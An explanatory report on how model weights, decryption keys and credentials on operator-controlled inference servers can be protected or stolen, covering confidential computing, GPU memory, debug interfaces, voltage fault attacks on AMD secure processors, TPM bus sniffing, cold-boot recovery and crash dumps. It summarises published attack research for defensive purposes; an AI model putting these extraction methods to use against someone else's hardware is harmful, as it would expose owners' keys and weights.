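# Protecting keys, model weights and credentials on inference hardware that someone else controls

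## Which secrets does an inference machine hold, and who can reach them?

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that turn an input into an answer. Running the model on new inputs is called inference, and it requires a machine with the weights loaded into memory. That machine is often outside the model developer's control, in a customer's server room, a rented data centre, a phone or a robot. The operator is whoever has administrative or physical control of the machine, and may be honest, careless, under legal compulsion or hostile. The model owner is the party whose weights run on the machine and who wants to keep them secret from the operator.

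Companies with valuable models have usually kept the weights on servers they manage and sold access over the network, but many customers would rather not send their data out. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators (the processors, mostly GPUs, that do a model's arithmetic), now publishes a design for running proprietary models on customers' own servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use NVIDIA hardware to protect weights on customers' premises.

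*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that inference exposes weights more than training does. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. A finished model is deployed in many identical copies, which stay unchanged on other people's hardware through millions of requests. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security needs most. Hardware protection of weights and other components during use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

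### The secrets on the machine

The weights are the largest secret and usually the most valuable. Anyone who copies them can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at little cost, and the owner cannot revoke the copy.

If the owner delivers the weights as an encrypted file, the machine also needs the key that decrypts them. It holds several shorter-lived keys too, which encrypt memory and the traffic between chips. These keys protect the same weights during the session and lose their value when it ends.

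Some keys are used to verify a machine's hardware and software. Every protected machine starts from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and fixed code that must be correct for the rest of the machine to be trusted. When the machine powers on, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware (the software built into a device). That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on. Remote attestation also depends on the root of trust. In remote attestation, the machine sends a distant party a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. The party checks the signature and compares the report with the values it expects before sending the machine any secret.

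The attestation key is the private key that signs such reports. A thief who copies it can forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the owner's key service may then send the model's key to the thief. Manufacturers therefore build the identity behind these signatures into the chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), each NVIDIA H100 accelerator leaves the factory with a unique device identity key burned into fuses that only one security processor on the chip can read. Nobody can change that key afterwards, so if it leaks, the remedy is to stop trusting the chip.

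An inference server may hold passwords and access tokens for outside services, such as a database, a logging service or the key service itself. These credentials are often the easiest secrets to find. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model inside protected hardware, yet the prototype's setup files contain an administrator's password and a service access key in readable text. The draft warns that this is bad practice and tells production users to delete the key service's setup file after configuration. Owners can cancel a stolen credential, unlike stolen weights, but until they notice the theft, the thief can use the credential to impersonate the machine on remote systems.

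Users' prompts and the model's answers pass through the same memory. When the operator is also the customer, these secrets belong to the operator, and the model owner is the outsider.

### Key wrapping

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte. Suppose its owner encrypts it with AES, the standard cipher, under a 32-byte key. Copying the terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about two and a quarter hours, and a careful owner might notice the traffic. The key fits in a single network packet, and a person could copy its 64 hexadecimal characters by hand.

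An operator usually has the encrypted file already, because it is stored on their own disk. Guessing the 32-byte key is infeasible, since there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possibilities. Whether the operator can read a terabyte of weights therefore depends entirely on whether they can get the key.

Key wrapping means encrypting one key under another, so that a short chain of keys guards the large file. The prototype that Bartock and colleagues describe has a chain of this sort:

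- The model key encrypts the weights.
- A fresh wrapping key, which the key service creates, encrypts the model key.
- A public key encrypts the wrapping key. The matching private key originated inside the protected part of the inference machine and stays there.

The operator can record all three ciphertexts (encrypted data) but would still lack the private key needed to decrypt the last one. The machine uses that private key to recover the wrapping key, which decrypts the model key, which in turn decrypts the weights.

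With this arrangement, the owner can admit a new machine by re-encrypting the 32-byte model key, not the terabyte of weights, and can make every copy of the encrypted file useless by destroying every copy of that key. But an attacker who obtains any key in the chain, along with the ciphertexts below it, can decrypt the weights. Wrapping also doesn't protect weights that the machine has already decrypted, because someone who can read them in memory doesn't need a key.

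### From the disk to the arithmetic units

Encryption at rest protects stored data, and encryption in transit protects data moving across a network or link. Both are routine, but conventional systems decrypt the data to process it. Encryption in use is meant to close that gap by keeping memory encrypted while a program works on its contents.

Confidential computing aims to protect data while it is being processed, using a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can attest to its state. A TEE is a region of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, is not meant to be able to read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP place a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) inside a TEE, creating a confidential virtual machine.

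The terabyte of weights is encrypted on disk, and the owner's key service holds the key. A remote administrator who copies the file or a visitor who steals the drive can't read the weights. Ordinary disk encryption is much weaker here. It stops a thief from reading the weights, but the operator holds the key and can still read them.

The processor then decrypts the weights into system memory, where a conventional server keeps them in plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who can read them there: the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), the host operating system, another tenant with enough privilege, or someone with physical access. In a confidential virtual machine, a circuit on the processor encrypts all data before it reaches the memory chips, using a temporary key that the hypervisor never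 receives. Software outside the virtual machine should find only ciphertext. To read the weights, an attacker needs a flaw in the processor's isolation, a way to tamper with the memory hardware, or a weakness in the software inside the virtual machine.

Next the weights cross PCIe, the standard link between processor and accelerator, in plaintext unless they are protected. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, in which a passive device on the link recovered neural networks without loss. They had no snooping hardware, so they reproduced the result in emulation.

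With confidential computing switched on, the accelerator cannot fetch data directly from the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Instead, NVIDIA's driver encrypts the weights again under a session key it shares with the accelerator and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory open to both sides. The accelerator then copies the ciphertext and decrypts it. An eavesdropper on the link or an administrator who reads the buffer gets only ciphertext. Asad and Grunseid measured this path at about 10 gigabytes per second for one B200, a data-centre accelerator of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the example model needs at least six. If eight each loaded an equal share in parallel at that rate, the transfer would take about 13 seconds.

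The weights now sit in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must end up as plaintext in a GPU's memory for the GPU to work on them. Accounts conflict on whether NVIDIA's chips encrypt HBM. Jain and colleagues write that on both the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation, the hardware controls who may read HBM but does not encrypt its contents, because every pass through the model reads the weights at full speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the same of the H100 but reports that Blackwell's B100 does encrypt HBM. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights in the B200's memory as encrypted, but theirs is a performance study and did not test the claim. A cautious model owner would assume that someone who could tap the wiring inside the package would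 find the weights in plaintext.

If nothing restricts access to accelerator memory, an attacker can read its contents without opening the package. Jain and colleagues dumped a GPU's memory with a modified driver and rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. The reconstruction worked because common serving software lays the weights out in large, orderly blocks, so the raw bytes reveal where each layer begins.

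The arithmetic units and the small caches beside them come last. The weights are unencrypted there. To reach the weights, an attacker must run code on the same accelerator, measure a side channel (an unintended signal, such as power use or electromagnetic emission, that depends on secret data) or probe the silicon.

### Four situations

When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the operator is a business with a contract and a reputation to protect. But it also has administrators, physical access to the machines and unlimited time, and the model owner may never learn what happens there. A contract deters a customer such as a bank from taking its servers apart, but does less to deter a dishonest employee.

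In a third-party data centre, the operator is a cloud company. Its staff have physical access, while the model owner usually controls the software. The model owner shares networks and sometimes machines with other customers, who may also be able to reach the weights. A government may also compel the company to cooperate.

A consumer or industrial device belongs to its buyer, who has it indefinitely. An attacker can buy several and ruin a few while learning how to open the next. Such a device often has to start without a network connection, in which case it cannot fetch its key from a remote service and must store a secret locally.

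Contracts and reputation do not restrain someone who has seized or captured a device, such as a police force, a thief or an army. The exposure depends on whether the device was running when it was captured and which secrets it retains without power. An owner who hears of the loss can cancel the device's credentials and refuse it further keys, but cannot reach anything already stored on it.

### Ranking the attackers

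An attacker's access and equipment together determine what they can attempt. The ranking here is coarser than the five security levels published by the research organisation RAND, but it separates the main kinds of attack.

| Access | With ordinary tools | With specialised electronics | With a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator | Reads disks, logs and unprotected memory; changes firmware and settings | Not applicable | Not applicable |
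| Brief visit | Takes a drive; resets the machine or cuts its power | Leaves a listening device on a link | Little, unless the visitor can remove a part |
| Unlimited custody | Repeats all of this at leisure | Taps the memory bus; disturbs a chip's voltage; records its power use | Opens chips and probes the circuits inside |

Confidential computing mainly addresses the top row. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against host administrators and anyone else with privileged access to the infrastructure, but excludes side channels and physical attack. Gu and colleagues say the design should also withstand an attacker who watches or alters traffic on the link, rewrites the accelerator's firmware or pulls the card out of its slot. They exclude attacks that open the package to reach HBM, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The risk of destroying the chip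 is a much stronger deterrent to an attacker with one captured machine than to one who can buy ten. Neither account guarantees that the machine will keep running, since an operator can always switch it off.

Some risk remains under any of these protections, because the machine must hold usable weights to compute. Jain and colleagues concede that an adversary with unrestricted physical control can always recover data at some level, and they aim only to make recovery cost as much as training an equivalent model. A defender can also shorten the time during which a secret can be read. This works well for the model key, which the machine can erase after the seconds or minutes of loading, but it does little for the weights, which stay in accelerator memory as long as the service runs.

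## How do debug ports, management controllers and induced faults expose secrets?

Servers and chips have built-in interfaces for inspecting a running machine. Factories use them to test new chips, engineers to trace faults, and data-centre staff to repair servers remotely. An attacker who gains access to one can sometimes read keys or weights without breaking any encryption. Manufacturers can lock most of these interfaces, but the locks depend on code that runs just after power-on, and researchers have repeatedly made that code fail.

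### Test ports, consoles and management controllers

JTAG (Joint Test Action Group) is a small set of pins that factories use to check that a chip is properly soldered to its board. Chip makers usually connect the same pins to debugging circuits, which can halt a processor and read or change its registers and memory. If the port is open, anyone who can attach a probe can read whatever the processor can read, including a key that software has just decrypted.

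A manufacturer can permanently close a debug port by blowing a fuse, a one-time switch in the silicon, before the chip ships. But then the manufacturer can't use the port to diagnose faulty chips that customers send back. Authenticated debug is a compromise in which the port stays locked until the person connecting uses a private key to sign a random challenge from the chip. A thief who stole the key could unlock the port, and a government could compel the manufacturer to unlock it.

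A serial console is a text connection that engineers use when a machine has no working screen or network. If the console is unprotected, anyone who connects to it can read the start-up messages, which sometimes contain secrets, and may be able to interrupt the start-up and open an administrator's command line. Manufacturers can leave the console out of production firmware or put a password on it.

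A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small second computer on a server's motherboard, with its own memory and network link. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that a technician who logs in to a BMC can use the main machine's screen and keyboard, control its power and replace its firmware. On an unprotected server, the technician can use this access to restart the machine under a different operating system and copy its disks. Data centres usually put these controllers on a separate network with strict logins.

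Devices on the PCIe link can also read and write system memory without involving the processor. This direct memory access (DMA) saves the processor from copying every disk block and network packet, but on an unprotected machine, a malicious device can use it to copy the whole of memory. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) recounts that attackers used to take the keys of BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, through FireWire ports, which also allowed DMA. The defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between devices and memory that holds a table of the addresses each device may use and blocks every other request.

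Passwords and address tables protect the operator from outsiders, but they give much less protection to a model owner who distrusts the operator, because the operator sets the BMC's password and the operator's hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables. Confidential computing adds a restriction that the hypervisor can't lift. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP let a device reach only the pages of a confidential virtual machine marked as shared, even if the IOMMU's tables would allow more.

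### How a fault defeats secure boot

Secure boot is the chain of signature checks that begins at the root of trust. Without it, an operator could replace the firmware on the flash chip with a version that copies out every key.

AMD's processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores. It holds the memory-encryption keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. On the server chips that researchers have studied most closely, it starts in three steps:

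1. Code in read-only memory loads AMD's public key from the flash chip and compares the key's hash (a short fingerprint of the data) with a value built into the read-only memory.
2. The same code uses that public key to check the signature on the secure processor's operating system.
3. The operating system checks the signature on the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines.

An operator can replace the public key in the flash chip with their own. The comparison in the first step should then fail, and the machine should stop. If it wrongly succeeds, later checks use the operator's key, and the machine accepts any firmware the operator has signed.

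Fault injection can make a chip produce a wrong result by pushing it outside the limits of voltage, clock speed or temperature within which it computes correctly. If the supply voltage dips for an instant, for example, a circuit may not settle in time, and the processor may skip an instruction or misread a bit. Even code without bugs can then give the wrong answer.

In the conference talk *One Glitch to Rule them All*, Buhren (2021) points out that most faults are useless to an attacker because they hang the system, reset it or produce an error. Only a rare one turns a rejection into an acceptance, so the attacker has to find the right moment and depth of voltage dip by trial and error, restarting the machine after each failure. A check at the start of boot is a convenient target because each attempt takes only seconds and a crash does the attacker no harm.

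### What researchers extracted from AMD's server chips

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021), the paper behind that talk, reports successful attacks on AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors. At the time, those were all the generations that supported encrypted virtual machines. The main equipment cost about $42. Preparing a Zen 3 machine took under four hours. The attack then ran unattended, making an attempt about every three seconds. The average time to success ranged from 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 chip to 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3 chip.

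The researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory once their own code was running on the secure processor. AMD's firmware includes a debug command that decrypts this memory, which normally works only if the virtual machine's owner allowed debugging at launch. On a Zen 2 system, Buhren and Krachenfels installed altered firmware that ran the command regardless of the owner's choice. Attestation still succeeded because the altered firmware did not change the virtual machine's measurement. A model owner who relied on that attestation would have released the model's key to a machine whose operator could read everything in system memory.

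They also extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its attestation keys. This result is more serious because an attacker doesn't need to touch the machine that runs the model. The attacker can buy another processor, extract its key in private, and use that key to sign false reports for the machine.

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. In its early chips the key never changed, so a thief could go on using it after AMD had fixed the flaw that exposed it. SEV-SNP, which arrived with the Zen 3 server chips, ties the key to the firmware's version numbers through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, with a single version number *v* between 0 and 255, the chip starts from a secret *s*₂₅₅ that comes from its fuses and computes

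*s*ₖ₋₁ = H(*s*ₖ)

where H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Firmware of version *v* receives *s*ᵥ, which is the result of 255 − *v* hashes. Version 5 firmware, for example, receives the secret after 250 hashes. Someone who breaks into it can hash further and obtain the secrets of versions 4, 3 and below, but can't go back up to version 6. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 6 and model owners insist on a version 6 key, the stolen secret is useless.

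This works only if attackers cannot choose their own version number. The number is in a signed header, and once the chip has accepted an attacker's public key, the attacker can sign any header. Buhren and Krachenfels set their firmware's version number to 255, so the chip applied no version hashes before passing on the derived secrets. They used those secrets to compute valid attestation keys for every possible firmware version of their Zen 3 chip.

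A firmware update can't repair this, because the vulnerable comparison runs from read-only memory and the secrets are fixed in fuses. For future chips, the researchers proposed voltage sensors that detect a dip and shut the system down, and boot code that repeats critical checks so that one fault is not enough. They doubted that protecting the link to the voltage regulator would help, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Even if the regulator were built into the processor, an attacker could still use electromagnetic pulses to cause faults without contact.

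They also suggested deriving the attestation key from a hash of the firmware's code instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive only a key tied to its own code, and no model owner would accept that key. However, every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and AMD's support for reporting an older version would stop working.

### Reading a disk key off the motherboard

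A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that stores keys and keeps a record of how the machine started. Many computers rely on one to unlock their encrypted disks. As each piece of firmware loads, the machine sends its hash to the TPM, which updates the record:

new record = H(old record ‖ hash of the new piece)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Software can add to the record but can't undo an entry without resetting the TPM. The disk-encryption program "seals" its key so that the TPM releases the key only when the record matches that of a normal start. Altered firmware would produce a different record, so the disk would stay locked.

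In many business machines the TPM is a separate, tamper-resistant chip, connected to the processor by unprotected wires on the motherboard. After a normal start, the TPM releases the disk encryption key and, in the simplest arrangement, sends it across those wires unencrypted. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier work in which Winter and Dietrich listened to this traffic with fairly inexpensive equipment. An operator could start the server normally, record the key, and decrypt the disk elsewhere.

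The TPM 2.0 standard also allows the processor and the TPM to encrypt the values they exchange, so someone who only listens records ciphertext. Encryption does less against an attacker who takes over the wires, because the TPM can't verify what the processor is running and relies on the hashes it receives. Such an attacker may be able to reset the TPM, send it the hashes of a normal start, and request the key. Winter and Dietrich showed that active interference on these wires could defeat the chain of trust that the TPM is supposed to enforce.

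Processor makers also offer TPMs that run as software on the processor's security core. These have no exposed wires to tap, and Jacob and colleagues knew of no attack that had read the traffic inside the chip. But such a TPM is only as secure as the core that runs it. AMD's runs on the AMD Secure Processor, so the same voltage attack applies to it.

Jacob and colleagues carried out this attack on one laptop and two desktop configurations with Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. They extracted a secret unique to each chip, derived from it the keys that encrypt the TPM's stored data, and recovered everything the TPM held. With practice, they could attack a new device in two to three hours using equipment that cost under $200. Because the secret never changes, an attacker who returns to the same machine needs only a copy of its flash chip and about 15 minutes of processing. An attacker could therefore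 extract the secret before a machine reaches its buyer and return for the data later.

Once an attacker has extracted the on-chip TPM's secrets, a PIN protects the disk only if it is long and the software mixes it into the encryption. A separate TPM slows guessing by enforcing delays. In Windows, it allows one guess every ten minutes after 32 wrong attempts, and Jacob and colleagues estimated that a typical four-digit PIN would last 3.5 days at that rate. An attacker who has the on-chip TPM's secrets can guess on their own hardware at about 1,000 attempts per second, and the same PIN lasts half a second. BitLocker mixes the PIN into the encryption, so a long passphrase still protects the disk. When the researchers examined the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll, it left the PIN check entirely to the TPM, so an attacker who had compromised the TPM didn't need the PIN.

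PINs are poorly suited to inference servers because someone would have to type one at every restart. If a server must restart unattended, only the TPM protects its disk key. Jacob and colleagues judge an on-chip TPM somewhat safer here, because a voltage attack is harder than tapping a wire. They prefer a separate TPM chip for private keys that never leave the TPM. Neither kind is a strong barrier to an operator with unlimited time, so a model owner has good reason not to store the model's key on the disk with only a TPM protecting it.

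### What AMD repaired, and what it did not

AMD responded to the TPM attack in August 2023 with a security bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, which rates the flaw as high severity and lists consumer and workstation processors from the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations as affected. AMD offered no firmware fix. It said that physical attacks fall outside these products' threat model, and suggested that computer makers look into a defence that uses a separate security controller on systems that have one.

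Software flaws in the same component, by contrast, can be fixed with a firmware update. After researchers found that a malformed command could make a TPM read past the end of a buffer, AMD released firmware that fixed the problem on its Zen 4 and Zen 5 desktop processors, Techzine reported.

Newer hardware fixed some of these weaknesses. Zen 3 blocked the method Jacob and colleagues had used to read protected key storage directly on earlier chips, but they could still get the value they needed another way. Zen 4 doesn't appear to have ended voltage attacks either. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), a database copy of an AMD bulletin from August 2025, reports that voltage faults on a Zen 4 desktop processor, the Ryzen 8600G, could make the TPM attack possible again and bypass secure boot. The entry attributes this to a report by outside researchers,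 and AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model. This is weaker evidence than the earlier papers, and because it concerns a desktop chip, it doesn't establish how well Zen 4 servers would resist such attacks. Intel had meanwhile added circuits to its own security core to detect voltage faults.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that EPYC Milan, the server version of Zen 3, could be attacked without physical access. They began with a flaw in how the boot code decrypts firmware, which AMD had mentioned briefly in a 2021 bulletin. After working out the details, they wrote altered firmware to the flash chip through the server's BMC and ran their own code on the secure processor.

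The hash chain is meant to keep the root secret away from firmware, including that code. But AMD had protected the sensitive fuses against reading and not properly against writing, which Shen and Qin exploited in two independent ways. They burned their own public key into the fuses, so that the chip accepted their firmware with a higher version number. They also recovered the root secret bit by bit through a side channel. Either method let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

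This attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware. A dishonest administrator has both, and SEV-SNP is meant to stop such an administrator, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as physical. If someone has already copied a root secret from a chip, a later update can't undo that.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a later bulletin published in August, describes a way for someone with physical access to run code on the secure processor, but gives little detail about the method. AMD considers this attack out of scope too, but released firmware defences for four server families, including its recent EPYC 9005 chips. The update for the EPYC 7003 series (Milan) did not change the boot loader's version number, so a model owner has to check a separate status bit, listed in the bulletin, to tell whether the machine has the defence.

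There may be no public equivalent for AI accelerators. Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 lists published attacks on NVIDIA hardware that use electromagnetic signals, shared caches, weak isolation between users and injected code, but no fault attack on the accelerator's secure boot. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of the relevant firmware is secret and few outsiders have been able to examine it. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an NVIDIA patent for circuits in separate power domains that monitor one another for voltage dips. They found the idea promising, but warned that some dips might cause a fault and still escape detection.

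### Confidential mode and developer mode on NVIDIA's accelerators

Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may change an accelerator's settings through the baseboard management controller (BMC), so the accelerator needs its own protection against the host server. It has its own secure boot chain, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

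NVIDIA's white paper also says that when a Hopper or Blackwell accelerator runs in confidential mode, JTAG is disabled and the BMC loses every path that could reach a customer's data, keeping access only to anonymous information about the card's health. An administrator can still see that a card is overheating, for instance, but should not be able to read the weights in its memory. The white paper gives no test results to support these claims by NVIDIA about its own products.

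Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, circuits that record how the accelerator is being used. They don't hold weights or prompts, but NVIDIA disables them because their readings could let an observer infer what the accelerator is doing. Developers still need the counters to find out why a model runs slowly, so NVIDIA provides a separate mode called CC-DevTools, which makes them readable again while keeping confidential mode's encryption and bounce buffers.

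A machine in developer mode can have authentic hardware, properly signed firmware and a valid signature on its attestation report. A verifier that checks only the signature would release the model's key to a machine with a known leak. The verifier must also check the mode listed in the report and reject anything except full confidential mode.

The same rule matters even more for processors, where debug mode can expose the data itself. AMD's debug command decrypts a virtual machine's memory if the launch settings permit it, and Intel's TDX has a comparable debug setting. A hostile operator could launch the owner's unmodified software with debugging allowed. The software's measurement would look correct, and the debug setting would be the only sign that the operator could read the weights.

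A single check is enough only while the machine keeps running in the same state. Gu and colleagues found that a change to the H100's confidential mode takes effect at the next reset, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a reset destroys the accelerator's encryption keys. An operator must therefore end the protected session to switch modes, and the owner's key service should require a new attestation report before releasing the model's key again. Some attacks bypass this rule, such as DDRop, which switches a protected machine into debug mode. A thief with a stolen attestation key can also forge a report that debugging is off, regardless of the machine's actual state.

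## What stays in memory after a crash, a reset or a power cut?

Memory residue is secret data left in memory, dumps or logs after the program that used it has stopped. An operator can sometimes obtain it just by restarting the machine. Residue can arise when memory chips hold their charge for a while after losing power, when software copies memory into files, or when a system gives one program's memory to another without clearing it.

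### Charge left in the memory cells

Servers keep their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as the presence or absence of charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller recharges every cell at a fixed interval, typically 32 or 64 milliseconds, which is short enough for even the leakiest cells. Most cells would keep their data much longer than that without being recharged, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Cooling extends the time further by slowing the leakage.

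When the power fails, memory cells lose their charge one by one. Each drifts towards a ground state, either 0 or 1, depending on its wiring. If power returns before most cells reach that state, the controller resumes recharging them and the remaining values stop changing. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power briefly, then restarts the machine with a small program that copies its memory. Alternatively, the attacker moves the memory modules to another machine and reads them there.

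Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured this decay in *Lest We Remember* (2008). They filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a test pattern, cut the power and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest-fading memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35 seconds. Newer, denser chips tended to fade faster. When the researchers cheaply cooled modules from four of the machines to about −50 °C, at least 99.9% of the bits survived a minute without power. One module lost 0.17% of its bits after an hour in liquid nitrogen.

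Even a few wrong bits make a cryptographic key useless, and guessing which ones changed is slow. Suppose a 256-bit key has equal numbers of ones and zeros, and about 10% of the ones have faded to zeros. The attacker sees roughly 140 zeros and has to work out which 12 used to be ones. The number of possibilities is

C(140, 12) > 2⁵⁶

or more than 7 × 10¹⁶.

Encryption software often leaves enough redundant data in memory for an attacker to recover a key from a damaged copy. The AES cipher expands its key by a fixed rule into a longer series of values, the key schedule, and many programs keep the whole schedule in memory to save time. For a 128-bit key, the schedule takes up 176 bytes, 11 times the length of the key. Because its values must agree with one another, an attacker can use it like an error-correcting code to repair the damage. Halderman and colleagues searched for the key whose schedule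 best matched the damaged copy. When 15% of the bits that could fade had faded, they recovered the key in a fraction of a second. At 30%, they recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds.

The schedule can also be used to locate the key. The researchers' program went through memory one byte at a time and tested whether the bytes that followed came close to forming a valid AES key schedule, which random data almost never does. They used it to open disks encrypted with several popular products, including BitLocker. If a computer's TPM released the disk key at every start without a password, the attack worked even on a machine stolen while switched off, because the thief could turn it on, wait for it to load the key, and then cut the power. An inference server that restarts unattended with only a TPM protecting its disk key has the same weakness, unless something else protects its memory.

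### DDR4, DDR5 and high-bandwidth memory

The newest modules in the 2008 study were DDR2, but servers now use DDR4 and DDR5. The firmware company 3mdeb tested non-ECC modules of both types, which lack the extra stored bits that let a server correct memory errors. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) says that most modules are unlikely to yield useful data after about ten seconds without power at room temperature, though some hold it longer. Kicksecure's *Cold Boot Attack Defense*, part of the documentation for a security-focused version of Linux, says that data lasted from a split second to several minutes in those tests.

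Servers generally use ECC modules, so these results are only a rough guide to what an operator could recover from a server. Halderman and colleagues thought error correction might even help an attacker. But ECC memory has to start in a known state, and the firmware on the high-end machines they examined overwrote it at every start, with no option to skip this. An attacker could still move the modules to a machine that didn't overwrite them. Kicksecure describes research from 2018 that got around overwriting at start-up by altering the firmware chip that stored the setting, and a hostile operator can often rewrite a server's firmware.

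Another change since 2008 is scrambling, in which the memory controller combines data with a pseudo-random pattern before storing it. Most modern systems did this by 2017, when Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues analysed its security in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*. Scrambling is meant to reduce the electrical interference that long runs of identical bits cause, and it is much weaker than encryption. Attackers who know the original contents of part of the memory, such as a block of zeros, can calculate the pattern there and use it to work out the rest. On some Intel machines, 128 bytes of known content were enough to unscramble an entire memory image. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) also treats scrambling as ineffective against cold-boot attacks, but adds that newer modules are harder to transplant than DDR2.

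Proper memory encryption, as in a confidential virtual machine, is a much better defence, because a transplanted module yields only ciphertext. Halderman and colleagues attached one condition, which is that the machine must destroy the encryption key when it resets or loses power. (Someone who can tamper with the memory bus while the machine is running has other options, which a later section covers.)

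Many smaller devices lack memory encryption. *T-Edge* (2024) notes that the standard version of TrustZone, the trusted execution environment on many Arm-based phones and embedded devices, doesn't encrypt memory and so can't stop a cold-boot attack. It also argues that the damage is typically limited to one application on one device. That is reasonable for a secret unique to the device, but a model's weights are the same on every device that runs it, so one successful attack is enough to steal them.

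Some designs keep secrets out of DRAM and store them in SRAM, which is on the processor chip and can't be unplugged. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack called Volt Boot that can still recover its contents. Chips often power their on-chip memory and processor cores separately, so an attacker who keeps the memory powered while the cores restart can preserve its contents without cooling.

None of these measurements covers HBM, the accelerator's own memory, and the DDR figures can't be assumed to apply to it. HBM is a form of DRAM, so its data must also fade gradually after power is lost, and the heat of a working accelerator probably speeds this up. Because HBM sits inside the accelerator's package, an attacker can't move it to another machine as they would a DDR module. It would be more practical to cut the accelerator's power for an instant, restart it, and read the memory with ordinary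 software. Whether that works depends on how reliably the accelerator's security engine clears the memory first, which the next section covers.

### Copies that software makes

When a program crashes, the operating system can save its memory to a file, called a core dump on Linux, so that developers can find the fault. A crash dump of the whole system can include the memory of every program that was running. If one of them held a key, the key may remain in the file until someone deletes it.

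Normal operation also copies memory to disk. When memory runs short, the operating system moves idle data to an area of the disk called swap. A computer that hibernates writes its memory to disk before switching off. Halderman and colleagues advised programmers to keep keys out of swap, and warned that hibernation may not protect keys unless waking the machine requires a secret stored elsewhere.

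When a GPU program fails, GPU programming tools can produce a core dump, which may include the weights and prompts in the accelerator's memory. Some systems also automatically upload error reports to a software supplier, which puts the data on machines that neither the operator nor the model owner controls.

Memory encryption doesn't protect crash dumps written from inside a confidential virtual machine. An operator who dumps the machine's memory from outside gets ciphertext, but the processor decrypts memory for software running inside, so a dump written by that software contains plaintext unless the software encrypts it. A hostile operator could provoke a crash and then collect the dump from the disk.

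### The stolen Microsoft key

It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether a dump leaked a key. In May and June 2023, a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. It used them to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021.

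Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this explanation in September:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed and produced a dump.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the dump, but missed it because of a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events.
3. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. A scanner that looked for credentials failed to notice the key.
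4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

Microsoft had no logs that showed the theft, because it had not kept them long enough, but called this the most probable explanation.

In March 2024, Microsoft published a correction saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had also described moving dumps out as part of its standard process, but it meant only that its rules did not forbid this at the time, as they do now. Microsoft's leading theory was still that staff mistakes had let the key leave the secure environment, and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

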